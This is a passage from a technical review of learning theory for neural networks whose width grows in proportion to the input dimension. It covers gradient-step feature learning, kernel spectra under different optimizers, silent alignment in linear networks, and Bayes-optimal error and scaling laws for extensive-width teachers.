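The new directions can separate coordinates that the first step combines. For the target x₁ + x₂ + x₁² − x₂², the first step learns only the direction of x₁ + x₂. According to Moniri and Hassani's formulas, β̂₁ then points along x₁ − x₂, provided the activation has a quadratic part. For x₁ + x₂ + x₁² + x₂², β̂₁ points along x₁ + x₂ again, so the second step adds no new direction. Dandi, Krzakala and colleagues had used the same two targets to illustrate their theory of repeated steps on fresh data at bounded width, and reached the same result.

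### Reusing the same data

Moniri and Hassani consider targets that are sums of single-index functions along perpendicular directions. They prove that a second step on fresh data cannot find a direction whose function has no linear part. The first step's β̂ contains no information about such a direction, and multiplying the labels by powers of β̂·x does not add any.

Reusing the data changes this because β̂ already contains the label of every training sample. For a sample xⱼ in the first batch,

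β̂·xⱼ = yⱼ‖xⱼ‖²/n + (1/n) Σᵢ≠ⱼ yᵢ(xᵢ·xⱼ),

and the first term is approximately (d/n)yⱼ. The direction β̂ₖ therefore weights each input by a polynomial in its label, with terms up to yᵏ⁺¹. A power of the label can have a linear part even if the label itself has none.

Moniri and Hassani use the cubic Hermite polynomial, y = (u·x)³ − 3(u·x), as an example. It has information exponent 3, so the first step does not align with u. Neither y nor y² has a linear part, but y³ does, and the inner product of β̂₂ with u converges to 324(d/n)². The second step therefore aligns with u if its size allows k = 2. The inner product shrinks as n/d grows, because each sample then has less influence on β̂.

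One experiment tested this on a tanh network with n = 40,000, d = 14,000, N = 20,000, α₁ = 0.3 and α₂ = 0.4. With reused data, the weight matrix had two outliers after the second step, and the second outlier aligned with u. There was no such alignment with fresh data. The theory allows k = 1 and k = 2 here, but tanh has no quadratic part, so the k = 1 direction is absent. The two outliers come from β̂ and β̂₂.

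The network still cannot learn even targets such as (u·x)² after two steps, because every power of an even function is even and so has no linear part. Moniri and Hassani do not calculate the test error after the second step, and they leave open the case where either exponent equals 1/2.

### Non-isotropic inputs and more steps

All these results assume isotropic Gaussian inputs, and this affects how useful a gradient step is. *Investigating the Early Signatures of Feature Learning in Deep Linear Networks* (2026) compares one step of feature learning with ordinary ridge regression. These networks use the identity activation, so they can represent only linear functions. With isotropic inputs, no step size beats ridge regression with the best penalty. When the inputs have one strong direction, a step can do better if the target depends on that direction strongly enough. Results for isotropic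 inputs may therefore understate the benefit of feature learning on structured data.

The theory also requires the number of steps to stay fixed as n, d and N grow. Ba and colleagues ran 50 steps with η = 0.2, and the test error of ridge regression on the trained features still followed the Gaussian prediction. When they trained the first layer for longer, Gaussian equivalence sometimes failed even though every step was small.

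## What full training does to the kernel at linear width

One or two gradient steps are rarely enough to fit the training data. When a linear-width network trains until its training error reaches zero, its kernels may or may not stay close to the initial ones. With the NTK scaling and small steps, the bulk of the kernels' eigenvalues stays the same. Larger steps, a different optimizer or a smaller output scale can change the kernels much more at the same width.

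### Gradient descent converges once N/d exceeds a constant

Wang and colleagues proved a convergence theorem for two-layer networks at linear width, with s = 1/√N, a smooth activation with mean zero, and Gaussian inputs. Gradient descent trains only the first layer, using the summed squared error divided by 2n as the loss. As in the NTK proofs, the inputs have length about one and the initial weights are standard Gaussians. In this convention, a learning rate of η moves the weights as far as a rate of η/d does in the one-step calculation of Ba and colleagues.

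Their first result is that, over any fixed number of steps with η of order one, the weight matrix (divided by √d) and both kernels change by at most order 1/n, so none of their eigenvalues moves in the limit. At this learning rate the training error takes about n steps to fall noticeably, so we can infer little about learning from this result.

The main theorem covers the whole of training. Let r(t) be the vector of training errors after t steps, and let α be a constant such that the smallest eigenvalue of the initial first-layer NTK is at least 4α². If N/d exceeds some constant, then with high probability

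‖r(t)‖ ≤ (1 − ηα²/(2n))ᵗ ‖r(0)‖

for learning rates up to order n, and the weights travel a total distance of at most 4‖r(0)‖/α.

The proof doesn't need the width to grow as a high power of n because Gaussian inputs are well spread, which keeps the smallest eigenvalue of the NTK above a constant that depends only on the activation. It uses the method of Oymak and Soltanolkotabi, whose width bound for such inputs, n²/d, is already linear in n when n is proportional to d.

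Wang and colleagues do not compute the constant that N/d has to exceed, so the theorem may not cover the ratio of 1.5 in their experiments.

### Why the theorem allows outliers

At the end of training, the rescaled weight matrix, the conjugate kernel and the NTK each differ from their initial values by a matrix whose Frobenius norm is at most a constant R. The average squared shift of a kernel eigenvalue is therefore at most R²/n, so the bulk of each kernel's spectrum keeps its limiting distribution.

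A single eigenvalue could still move by as much as R. After one gradient step, a rank-one change of constant size was enough to produce an outlier aligned with the target. The theorem therefore guarantees a perfect fit and an unchanged bulk, but not lazy training. Wang and colleagues state this limitation and use experiments to find out when outliers appear.

### One network, four ways of training it

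All the main experiments use n = 2000, N = 1500 and d = 1000, with a rescaled tanh activation and the same initial weights. Each label is the sum of a softplus function (a smooth version of ReLU) of one projection of the input, a small multiple of the input's squared length, and noise with standard deviation 0.3. Both layers train until the network fits the data.

The training methods are gradient descent, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), and Adam. SGD computes each step from a random batch of samples, and Adam adapts the step size for each weight separately. The benchmark for lazy training is regression with the initial NTK.

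| Method | Learning rate | Test error | Spectra after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 5 | 0.364 | Bulk unchanged |
| SGD, small steps | 0.1 | 0.369 | Bulk unchanged |
| SGD, large steps | 22 | 0.238 | Bulk plus an outlier |
| Adam | 0.092 | 0.211 | Heavy tail |
| Lazy benchmark | – | 0.319 | Same as at initialization |

The two runs with unchanged spectra did slightly worse than the lazy benchmark, and the other two did clearly better. Wang and colleagues also trained the same network by SGD at many learning rates, stopping each run once the training loss fell below 10⁻⁵. An outlier appeared only above a certain learning rate. Above that rate, the leading singular vector of the weight matrix aligned with the target direction, and the leading eigenvectors of both kernels aligned with the labels.

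The width was the same in every run, so whether a network leaves the lazy regime depends on the step size and optimizer as well as the width.

All of these networks could have reached their test errors without learning a nonlinear function. The linear part of softplus accounts for about 92% of its variance. With the target scaled to variance one, the best linear predictor therefore has an error of about 0.08, or 0.17 if the test labels contain noise, and both are below 0.211. The gains over the lazy benchmark could come from a better estimate of the linear part, as they do after a single step of constant size.

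### Heavy tails and real data

After training with Adam, the spectrum is heavy-tailed, with many eigenvalues far beyond the initial bulk. Earlier studies had found such spectra in well-trained large models. In one experiment, the target depended on five directions, which Wang and colleagues compared with the top 100 eigenvectors of WᵀW. The eigenvectors captured these directions much better after training with Adam than with gradient descent or SGD, and the Adam network also predicted best.

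A heavy tail does not help if it is unrelated to the target. When Wang and colleagues drew the initial weights from a Cauchy distribution, which often produces extreme values, the spectrum had a heavy tail from the start. After SGD training, the network had a test error of 1.475, worse than always predicting the mean.

Their tests on real data show a similar pattern. A small convolutional network classified images from two CIFAR-10 classes with 79% accuracy after gradient descent, 84% after SGD and 86.4% after Adam. The NTK spectrum hardly changed under gradient descent, developed a heavier tail under SGD and changed most under Adam. No new outlier appeared, because the initial NTK already had several.

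They also fine-tuned BERT, a pre-trained language model, to classify the sentiment of tweets. Its conjugate kernel had a heavy tail before fine-tuning. The largest eigenvalue fell and then rose, while its eigenvector became more aligned with the new labels. These experiments show that the same kinds of spectra occur in practical networks, but they do not test the linear-width limit.

### The effect of output scale in linear networks

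Bordelon and Pehlevan (2025), in *Deep Linear Network Training Dynamics from Random Initialization*, isolated the effect of the output scale. They derived the full course of training for networks with identity activations when n, d and N grow in proportion. They used dynamical mean-field theory, which physicists developed for disordered magnets. It replaces the many interacting neurons of a layer with one typical neuron, driven by random noise and a memory of its past. The strengths of the noise and the memory must agree with the average behaviour of the neurons it replaces.

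The output scale in this model is s = 1/(γN), and the features move at a rate proportional to γ. In the mean-field version, γ is constant. In what Bordelon and Pehlevan call the NTK parameterization, γ is proportional to √(d/N), so s is 1/√(Nd) up to a constant, which is smaller than the 1/√N of Wang and colleagues. The features therefore move in both versions at any fixed N/d. In the NTK version, however, they move less as N/d increases, and training becomes lazy as N/d goes to infinity.

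Under the mean-field scaling, wider networks learn faster and the best learning rate stays about the same, whereas under the NTK scaling they can train more slowly and need a higher learning rate. This difference matters because engineers often tune the learning rate on a small model and reuse it for a large one.

Lauditi, Pehlevan and Bordelon (2026), in *Spectral Dynamics in Deep Networks*, extended the method to the singular values of the weight matrices. In deep linear networks at linear width, outliers leave the bulk at nearly the same time for different N/d under mean-field scaling, but at very different times under NTK scaling. The largest NTK eigenvalue behaves the same way. Since this eigenvalue limits the largest stable learning rate, its behavior helps explain why the best rate carries over between values of N/d under mean-field scaling but not under NTK scaling.

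For nonlinear networks, their theory covers only the infinite-width limit, with the input dimension, batch size and number of steps fixed. It predicts a fixed bulk with a few growing outliers. This matched convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, but not networks with very many outputs, such as language models, in which training reshaped the entire bulk.

### Silent alignment

The whole bulk also changes in a linear network whose number of outputs p grows in proportion to d. Martin, Bach and Biroli (2026), in *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks*, solved the training dynamics of such a network exactly. The network computes UVᵀx, where V is the d-by-N matrix of first-layer weights and U is the p-by-N matrix of output weights. N also grows in proportion to d but stays below it.

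The solution assumes whitened inputs, meaning that (1/n) Σⱼ xⱼxⱼᵀ is exactly the identity. Gaussian inputs with n proportional to d do not satisfy this, so one would first have to transform them. With whitened inputs, the training loss is a constant plus

½‖UVᵀ − C‖², where C = (1/n) Σⱼ yⱼxⱼᵀ,

and the norm is the Frobenius norm. Training therefore amounts to approximating the matrix C. Initially U is zero and V is √(2ρ) times a random matrix with orthonormal columns, where ρ is small. Gradient flow then gives

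dU/dt = (C − UVᵀ)V and dV/dt = (C − UVᵀ)ᵀU.

While the weights are small, UVᵀ is negligible. Let u and v be the sizes of the two weight matrices along a singular direction of C with singular value σ. If we ignore mixing between directions, the equations reduce to du/dt = σv and dv/dt = σu. Their solution is u = v₀ sinh(σt) and v = v₀ cosh(σt), so the prediction along this direction grows like ρe^(2σt).

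The ratio between two such parts is about e^(2(σ₁−σ₂)t), whatever the value of ρ. The network's singular directions therefore line up with those of C in a time that does not depend on ρ. But each part becomes large enough to affect the loss only at about

t = ln(1/ρ)/(2σ).

With ρ = 10⁻⁸ and singular values of 2 and 0.5, the first part is about 400 times the second at t = 2, but its size is still only about 10⁻⁵. The first part becomes visible in the loss at about t = 4.6, and the second at about t = 18.4. The alignment is called "silent" because it happens while the loss is still at its initial value.

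By time s·ln(1/ρ), the network has learned the singular values of C above 1/(2s), and the remaining excess loss comes from the smaller ones. In a small network, the loss falls in steps, one for each singular value, but these merge into a smooth decline in the high-dimensional limit. Learning stops when the network has learned the N largest singular values, or all the nonzero ones if there are fewer than N.

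Martin and colleagues derived exact spectra for every moment of training by combining a known closed-form solution with a fixed-point equation of the Marchenko–Pastur type. The predicted distributions matched simulations with d = 500. Martin and colleagues also calculated how fast the learned subspace approaches its final position when ρ is small. The squared distance falls exponentially if N exceeds the rank of C, but only like 1/t if N is smaller, because the network then has to separate singular values just above the cutoff from others just below it.

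The conjugate kernel of this network is proportional to XᵀVVᵀX. At initialization, VVᵀ is 2ρ times the projection onto a random N-dimensional subspace, so its nonzero eigenvalues are all equal. After training, nearly all the eigenvalues that matter for the prediction equal singular values of C, and the eigenvectors are singular vectors of C. The kernel changes completely, and its eigenvectors begin to rotate before the training loss changes. If N were at least d, this initialization would favour no direction, and the prediction's singular vectors would be aligned with C from the start.

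The results apply only to linear networks with this special initialization, and they describe the training loss, not the test error. Martin and colleagues expect the early alignment even without whitened inputs, because the terms involving the input covariance are negligible while the weights are small.

### Nonlinear networks at widths proportional to d

For nonlinear networks, the available theories of long training use approximations, other sample sizes or other limits. In *Mesoscopic learning dynamics of extensive-width neural networks*, Zhou, Barbier and Goldt (2026) keep N proportional to d but train by SGD on a fresh sample at every step, so the number of steps equals n. The labels come from a network of the same shape with random Gaussian weights. All output weights are fixed at one, and s = 1/√N.

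Their equations for the early stages assume that the inner products between the network's neurons and the teacher's stay Gaussian. Under this assumption, learning happens in stages:

- After about d/η steps, the network learns the linear part of the target.
- After about d²/η steps, it learns the quadratic part.
- Much later, individual neurons align with individual teacher neurons, which Zhou and colleagues call specialization.

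The time until specialization depends on r, the lowest degree above two in the activation's Hermite expansion. At a fixed learning rate, this time is of order N^(1+r/2) up to logarithmic factors, which gives N³ for ReLU (r = 4) and N^2.5 for tanh (r = 3). Simulations with N = d up to 560 followed this formula for r from 3 to 6. Without further assumptions about the gradient noise, the learning rate would have to shrink as the network grows, and the estimated time would rise to about N^r.

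In one pass over a number of samples proportional to d, the network can therefore learn at most the linear part of such a target. Until specialization, the network learns no more about the target than a kernel method can from order d² samples.

The quadratic stage shows why eigenvalues alone are an unreliable test for lazy training. By the end of this stage, WᵀW equals the teacher's corresponding matrix, so its eigenvectors have become the teacher's. But its limiting spectrum is the same as at the start, because the initial weights and the teacher's weights are both Gaussian.

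Specialized networks do not always match the teacher exactly. A ReLU neuron can align with the negative of a teacher neuron's weight vector, because ReLU neurons with opposite weights have the same even-degree terms. If the output weights are fixed, the network then gets stuck at a positive error. In the simulations, tanh networks eventually matched the teacher. All these timescales are for training on fresh samples, and reusing data could shorten them.

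*High-Dimensional Analysis of Gradient Flow for Extensive-Width Quadratic Neural Networks* (Martin, Biroli and Bach, 2026) does reuse the data, but it restricts the activation to a quadratic function and lets n grow like d². With a penalty on the weights, gradient flow reaches the lowest possible value of the training objective once the width passes a threshold below d, while narrower networks get stuck at higher values. With noisy labels, the test error shows double descent as n varies. Several steps of the derivation are not rigorous, including one that replaces the quadratic features with Gaussian ones.

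### Learning that takes more than a fixed number of steps

Other theories of long training let N grow large only after n and d. In Montanari and Urbani's theory, growth in the output weights may explain why mean-field networks eventually return to the test error of a fixed kernel. To fit noisy labels exactly, these weights grow from order one to order √N, which turns the prefactor 1/N into an effective 1/√N and so moves the network from mean-field to NTK scaling.

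Montanari and Wang (2026), in *Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, study targets such as (u·x)², which a linear-width network cannot learn in two steps of the kind that Moniri and Hassani analysed. They call a direction hard if knowing the label does not change the expected projection of the input onto it, even when the projections onto the target's other directions are known. They prove that the weights remain uncorrelated with every hard direction after any fixed number of gradient steps.

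The next stage of training depends on the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. If n/d is above a threshold, the Hessian develops an isolated negative eigenvalue whose eigenvector correlates with a hard direction. The loss curves downward along this eigenvector, so a small initial overlap of order 1/√d can grow exponentially and become visible after order log d steps. Below the threshold, no eigenvector of the Hessian carries information about the hard directions.

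For a single neuron with the smooth activation GELU and the target (u·x)², the predicted threshold is about six samples per dimension, and simulations with d from 1000 to 4000 agreed with this prediction. The best spectral algorithm needs only half a sample per dimension, so gradient descent on this neuron needs about twelve times as much data.

The theory also offers an explanation of *grokking*, in which a network's test error falls long after its training error. In a run with d = 5000 and 17.5 samples per dimension, the training loss fell first while the test loss stayed near its initial value. The neuron then aligned with the direction u, and the gap between the two losses closed. Closer to the threshold, the negative eigenvalue is less separated from the bulk, and the delay is longer.

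The theorems describe the Hessian after a fixed number of steps. The account of how it affects later training rests on a heuristic argument, which the simulations support. When N is large, the smallest eigenvalues of the Hessian match those of a block-diagonal matrix, with one block per neuron, up to an error of order 1/N. But the proof takes n and d to infinity first, so it does not apply when N grows in proportion to them.

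## The best achievable error at linear width

When gradient descent fails to learn a target, either the samples contain too little information or the algorithm misses information they contain. To tell these cases apart, researchers calculate the Bayes-optimal error, the lowest average test error that any method can reach with unlimited computing power. For targets that are themselves networks of width proportional to the input dimension d, no method beats ridge regression on the raw inputs when the number of samples n is proportional to d. When n is proportional to d², the best learner can recover individual neurons, but practical algorithms may need exponential time to do so.

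### A random teacher and an averaging learner

In these calculations the labels come from a teacher network with random weights, whose width N is proportional to d. The learner has the same architecture. It knows the activation, the noise level and the distribution of the weights, but not the particular weights. By Bayes' rule, the probability density of weights W after seeing the data is proportional to

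p(W) · exp( −Σⱼ (yⱼ − f_W(xⱼ))² / (2τ²) ),

where p is the distribution of the teacher's weights and τ² is the noise variance. This density is the posterior. The learner predicts the average of f_W(x) over the posterior, and this average has the lowest possible expected squared error. Without noise, it runs over all networks that fit the training data exactly.

With Nd unknown weights, the average is usually too hard to compute, but theory can still predict its error. If the averaging learner fails, no algorithm can succeed with that many samples. When gradient descent fails but the averaging learner succeeds, the samples are sufficient and the obstacle is computational.

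The limits hold on average over random teachers. A single-index target would be an extremely atypical teacher, so a network that beats linear prediction on such a target after one gradient step does not contradict the limits.

In this setup, the teacher's weights have the same distribution, given the data, as a random draw from the posterior. The prediction from a single draw therefore has exactly twice the squared error of the average prediction over the posterior, measured against the noiseless target.

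### How the data rescale a kernel

At infinite width, this kind of Bayesian learning is regression with a fixed kernel. Li and Sompolinsky (2021) and Pacelli and coauthors (2023) studied what changes when the width is only proportional to n. The simplest case is a network with one hidden layer and the identity activation, f(x) = (1/√N) Σᵢ aᵢ wᵢ·x, with unit-norm inputs, noiseless labels and standard Gaussian priors on all weights.

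For given output weights a, the outputs on the training set are Gaussian with covariance cK, where K = XᵀX and c = ‖a‖²/N. The number c is close to 1 before the network sees any data. Afterwards, the logarithm of its probability density is, up to smaller terms,

(N/2)(ln c − c) − (n/2) ln c − yᵀK⁻¹y/(2c).

The first term comes from the prior and is of order N, while the others come from the data and are of order n. If N is much larger than n, the prior wins and c stays at 1. If they are proportional, the most likely value solves

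c² − (1 − n/N)c = yᵀK⁻¹y/N.

Suppose n = N and the labels are twice as large as the prior predicts, so yᵀK⁻¹y/n is 4 instead of 1. Then c = 2, which means the data have doubled the kernel.

Without noise, rescaling the kernel by c affects only the uncertainty, because the average prediction, K(x, X)K⁻¹y, does not contain c. With noise, the ridge penalty becomes τ²/c, so the effective regularization depends on the data.

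The features also change slightly. In the noiseless case, the conjugate kernel after learning is on average

(1 − 1/N)K + yyᵀ/(cN).

Each entry changes by only about 1/N, but the second term has an eigenvalue of ‖y‖²/(cN), which stays of order one when n and N are proportional. The hidden layer therefore learns only the direction of the labels, and the bulk of its spectrum does not change.

This calculation is exact for the identity activation if K is invertible. Cui, Zdeborová and Krzakala (2023) note in *Optimal Learning of Deep Random Networks of Extensive-width* that the claim for ReLU and sign activations is a conjecture, which assumes that certain quantities are Gaussian. When the labels come from a teacher that matches the prior, yᵀK⁻¹y/n is close to 1, so c stays at 1 and there is no rescaling.

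### With n proportional to d, linear regression is optimal

Cui and colleagues derived the Bayes-optimal error for teachers with any fixed number of hidden layers, when n, d and all the widths grow in proportion. They found that the teacher is as hard to learn as a linear function with noisy labels,

y = √ρ · θ·x/√d + √ε_r · ξ,

where θ is a random vector and ξ is Gaussian noise. The signal strength ρ is the variance of the teacher's linear part, and ε_r is the variance of everything else, including any real label noise. The teacher's nonlinear part is deterministic, but with so few samples nobody can distinguish it from noise.

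The derivation has to extend Gaussian equivalence to weights that depend on the training data. The learned weights are drawn from the posterior, so they have the same distribution as the teacher's weights. Considered alone, they therefore look random, and random weights satisfy the conditions for the equivalence. Cui and colleagues also conjecture that no learned neuron aligns with any teacher neuron by more than about 1/√d.

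For isotropic inputs, let e be the error on the linear part. Their result then amounts to

e = 1 / ( 1/ρ + (n/d)/(ε_r + e) ),

and the total error is e + ε_r. Take a teacher with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, shifted to have mean zero, and no label noise. The linear part accounts for 73% of the target's variance. With four samples per dimension, the best possible error is 34% of the variance, and more samples can reduce it only to 27% as long as n stays proportional to d. With two such layers, each rescaled to variance one, the linear share is 0.73², so at least 46% of the variance is out of reach.

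The optimal method is ordinary ridge regression with penalty ε_r/ρ, the noise-to-signal ratio of the equivalent linear problem. Infinite-width kernel regression does equally well with the right explicit penalty, which can be negative because of self-induced regularization. For a tanh teacher and a kernel built from the sign function, the best penalty was about −0.24. Random features at finite width do slightly worse because the random first layer distorts the directions in which the target is linear. In one classification example, logistic regression came within about 10⁻⁴ of the optimal error rate.

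In simulations with d = 500 and a tanh teacher of width 700, ridge regression matched the predicted optimum, and a network of 1500 neurons trained by gradient descent did no better. The formulas behind this prediction were conjectures based on the replica method. In *Information-theoretic reduction of deep neural networks to linear models*, Camilli, Tieplova and colleagues (2025) have since proved that deep networks reduce to linear models in this regime.

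This resembles the lower bound for fixed features, but here the learner can train every weight, and the problem is hard because the target has order d² unknown weights. Cui and colleagues therefore expected samples proportional to d² to be enough. In a small test with d = 30 and a ReLU teacher of 20 neurons, a network trained with Adam reached an error of about 10⁻⁵ at sample sizes of this order. The best kernel's error was roughly a thousand times larger.

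### As many samples as weights: quadratic networks

The first formula for n proportional to d² came from Maillard, Troiani and colleagues (2024), in *Bayes-optimal learning of an extensive-width neural network from quadratically many samples*. They considered teachers with the activation z² and equal output weights,

f\*(x) = (1/N) Σᵢ (wᵢ·x)²/d = xᵀSx/d, with S = WᵀW/N.

The labels depend on the weights only through the d-by-d matrix S, and they are linear in S. Learning the network is therefore a linear regression whose unknown is a matrix with a known random structure.

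Without noise, the best learner recovers S perfectly once n/d² exceeds

- N/d − (N/d)²/2, if N is at most d,
- 1/2, if N is larger.

The threshold matches the number of unknowns in the teacher. If d = 1000 and N = 500, the teacher has 500,000 weights, but rotating the neurons among themselves leaves WᵀW unchanged. Subtracting the N(N−1)/2 ≈ 125,000 independent rotations leaves about 375,000 unknowns, and the formula gives a threshold of 375,000 samples. When N ≥ d, the teacher has as many unknowns as a d × d symmetric matrix, about d²/2.

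Below the threshold, the error falls continuously as n grows. When the teacher's width is a small fraction of d, the best learner does no better than predicting the mean until it has half a sample per weight, and it becomes perfect at one sample per weight.

Maillard and colleagues also proposed an algorithm that reaches this error in polynomial time, according to their analysis. It repeats three steps:

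1. Use the current estimate of S to predict the labels, with a correction for the fact that the estimate already depends on them.
2. Add a weighted sum of the prediction errors times the matrices xⱼxⱼᵀ − I to the estimate, which gives S plus approximately Gaussian noise.
3. Remove some of the noise by adjusting the eigenvalues of this matrix and keeping its eigenvectors.

On noiseless data, gradient descent from a random start fitted the training set exactly and reached about twice the optimal test error. Averaging its predictions over many random starts brought the error very close to the optimum. This would happen if each run ended at a random draw from the posterior, but why gradient descent would behave this way remains unexplained.

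In 2024 the error formula had only a heuristic derivation. Xu, Maillard and colleagues (2025) proved it in *Fundamental Limits of Matrix Sensing*, for N/d converging to any value except 1 and for labels with some added noise. They first showed that Gaussian matrices can replace the matrices xⱼxⱼᵀ − I without changing the limit. They then interpolated between the resulting regression problem and the simpler problem of removing noise from a matrix. They believe the added noise is unnecessary, but the proof does not directly cover the noiseless threshold.

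A learner that knows S exactly still cannot tell which neurons produced it, because with Gaussian weights every rotated version of W is equally plausible. Perfect prediction is therefore possible without recovering any individual neuron.

### When individual neurons become recoverable

Other activations remove this ambiguity. *Optimal generalisation and learning transition in extensive-width shallow neural networks near interpolation* (Barbier, Camilli and colleagues, 2025) develops a theory for them. Two later papers by the same group, *Statistical mechanics of extensive-width Bayesian neural networks near interpolation* (2025) and *Statistical physics of deep learning* (2025), treat neurons of unequal strength and networks with more layers. All three papers use heuristic calculations that combine the replica method with an integral over rotation matrices, and their results agree with simulations.

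The theory splits the teacher's output by polynomial degree. The linear part depends on d numbers, which are easy to estimate from order d² samples. The quadratic part depends on a d-by-d matrix, the sum of aᵢwᵢwᵢᵀ over neurons, which the learner can estimate gradually, as in a quadratic network. The cubic part has about d³/6 coefficients, too many to estimate separately. But these coefficients are all functions of the same Nd weights, so a learner that finds the weights recovers the cubic and all higher-degree parts at once.

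As n/d² increases, the best learner therefore goes through two phases. In the universal phase, it learns the linear and quadratic parts and treats the rest as noise. Its error in this phase is the same whether the teacher's weights are Gaussian or, for example, all ±1. In the specialization phase, its individual neurons align with the teacher's, and the error falls faster.

Specialization requires breaking the rotation symmetry. Activations with terms above degree two break it even when the weights are Gaussian. With a purely quadratic activation, specialization requires discrete weights such as ±1, because rotating them generally produces other values.

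The strength of a neuron is the size of its output weight. If all the strengths are equal, nearly all neurons specialize at the same sample size. If the strengths vary continuously, Barbier and colleagues predict an infinite sequence of transitions, in which the strongest neurons specialize first. Knowing the output weights in advance makes no difference to the learner in the limit, because there are only N of them among Nd unknowns.

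An optimally trained network of this kind clearly outperforms a model with fixed features. In simulations with d = 150 and 75 neurons, Barbier and colleagues found that the network had lower error than a random features model for ReLU and tanh activations, even though the random features model had about three times as many features as the network had weights.

In that comparison, however, the sampling algorithm started close to the teacher's weights, which no real learner knows. Without such a start, the specialized solution can be very hard to find. For ±1 weights, a standard Monte Carlo sampler got stuck at a worse solution. For Gaussian weights, both Adam and a more efficient sampler could find the specialized solution, but for some teachers the time they needed grew exponentially with d. These hard teachers tend to have discrete output weights, and for other distributions the evidence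 is inconclusive. An extension of Maillard and colleagues' algorithm cannot find the specialized solution, but it reaches the error predicted for the universal solution at every sample size. It is an open question whether any polynomial-time method does better on the hard teachers.

One-pass stochastic gradient descent also does not reach the information limit. Zhou and colleagues estimated that it needs N^2.5 samples for tanh networks, more than the order d² that the best learner needs.

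For deeper teachers, the October paper predicts separate transitions for each layer. The layers nearest the input specialize first, and deeper targets need more data. The theory restricts the activations to keep the number of equations manageable. With two hidden layers, they must have no quadratic part. With three or more, they must also have no linear part, which rules out most standard activations.

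### Learning unequal neurons one at a time

Nguyen and Barbier (2026), in *Sharp feature-learning transitions and Bayes-optimal neural scaling laws in extensive-width networks*, calculated how the error falls when a few neurons matter much more than the rest. Their teacher is

f\*(x) = Σᵢ vᵢ σ(wᵢ·x),

with perpendicular weight vectors of length one and strengths vᵢ whose squares sum to 1. The width N is proportional to d, n is much larger than d, and the activation has no quadratic part. A learner with this much data can determine the linear part exactly, so only the higher degrees matter.

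The argument uses the cavity method and is heuristic. Consider neuron i alone. The learner subtracts its best estimate of all the other neurons, and what it does not know about them acts as extra noise. If ε is the total error, this leaves a problem with one neuron and a signal-to-noise ratio of

snrᵢ = (n/d) vᵢ² / (τ² + ε).

Let qᵢ be the overlap, the inner product between teacher neuron i and its counterpart in a posterior draw. It is the value of q that maximizes

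snrᵢ · g(q) + q + ln(1 − q),

where g(q) is the average of σ(z)σ(z′) over two standard Gaussians with correlation q. The first term is larger when the neuron explains the labels better, and the other two reflect how few weight vectors have a large overlap with the teacher's. The total error closes the system:

ε = Σᵢ vᵢ² (g(1) − g(qᵢ)).

When g(q) has no linear or quadratic term, it is at most of order q³ for small q, while q + ln(1 − q) is about −q²/2. The loss from a small overlap therefore always exceeds the gain, and the best q stays at zero until a value well away from zero becomes better. For the normalized cubic Hermite polynomial, g(q) = q³, and the best overlap jumps from 0 to about 0.65 at a ratio of 1.456. As n grows, the neurons cross the threshold one after another in order of strength, and the error drops a little each time.

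Each recovered neuron contributes an error of order d/n, because it has d weights to estimate. Each unrecovered neuron contributes its full variance, of order vᵢ². Suppose vᵢ is proportional to i^(−β) with β > 1/2, and take β = 1. Then vᵢ² is proportional to 1/i², and neuron i is recoverable if (n/d)/i² exceeds a constant. So

- the number of recoverable neurons is proportional to √(n/d),
- their total error is √(n/d) · d/n = √(d/n),
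- the remaining neurons contribute the sum of 1/i² beyond √(n/d), which is also about √(d/n).

The error therefore falls as n^(−1/2), which is the general law n^(1/(2β) − 1) with β = 1. Quadrupling the data doubles the number of recoverable neurons and halves the error. Once n is of order N²d (N^(2β)d in general), all N neurons are recoverable. After that, more data only improves the estimates, and the error falls as Nd/n.

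The constants depend strongly on the label noise. The table gives the solution of the equations for the cubic activation with β = 1, N = 100 and d = 200.

| Recoverable neurons | Optimal error | Samples needed, τ² = 0.01 | Samples needed, τ² = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.095 | 5000 | 52,000 |
| 50 | 0.014 | 29,000 | 1.2 million |
| 100 | 0.004 | 68,000 | 4.8 million |

With strong label noise, going from 10 to 50 neurons takes 23 times as much data, close to the factor of 25 in the scaling law. With weak label noise, it takes only six times as much, because most of the initial noise comes from the unrecovered neurons and disappears as the learner recovers them. With weak noise, the error also falls at least as fast as 1/n from the start. The slower scaling law therefore applies when label noise exceeds the noise from unrecovered neurons.

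When n is proportional to d², only about √d neurons can be recovered from a teacher with β = 1, but the optimal error still goes to zero as 1/√d. If the neurons all have similar strengths, the error stays constant as d grows at any fixed n/d².

Nguyen and Barbier sampled from the posterior at dimensions of a few hundred, and the overlaps and errors matched their predictions. But they started the sampler with the recoverable neurons already equal to the teacher's, so these runs do not test how many neurons are recoverable. Defilippis and colleagues had earlier found the same exponents for teachers with few neurons and activations with a quadratic part, which suggests that the exponents do not depend on the number of neurons or on whether the activation has a quadratic part.

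For two hidden layers and activations that start at degree three, the strengths matter less. Nothing is learnable until n reaches the order of the number of first-layer weights. The first layer and the strongest second-layer neurons then become recoverable together, since neither layer is useful without the other. For larger n, the error falls as 1/n for every distribution of strengths.

### Students trained with Adam

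Nguyen and Barbier also trained ordinary networks with Adam on data from a tanh teacher with N = 100, d = 200 and β = 1. The noise variance was 0.01, about a tenth of the variance of the teacher's nonlinear part. The students had 10 to 100 neurons, and each result averages nine runs.

For a given sample size, the test error at first fell roughly in proportion to one over the student's width. This error came from the teacher neurons that the student was too narrow to represent. Beyond a certain width, the error rose again. With two samples per teacher weight, a narrower student predicted better than one with 100 neurons, the same number as the teacher.

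The best width was close to the number of recoverable neurons. According to Nguyen and Barbier, a wider student fits noise because its additional neurons fit directions that the data do not determine. The averaging learner also has 100 neurons, but it avoids this problem because it averages over the many networks that fit the data instead of selecting one, so its estimates of the unrecoverable neurons cancel out.

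A student near the best width followed both scaling laws, with an error somewhat above the optimum. At the largest sample sizes, its error fell more slowly than 1/n because it did not learn the weakest neurons in the teacher, about 5% of the total. The experiments cannot show whether Adam needs a higher signal-to-noise ratio than the best learner or whether different training settings would have recovered these neurons.

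## Is linear width closer to the networks people train?

The claim that linear width is realistic can mean that real networks have similar proportions, that the formulas predict real test errors, or that the theorems cover real training. The evidence differs for each. Most real networks are much narrower, relative to their training sets, than those in linear-width simulations. The evidence is stronger that the formulas for fixed features predict real test errors, because the same mathematics works without fixed ratios and on real images.

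### The case for linear width

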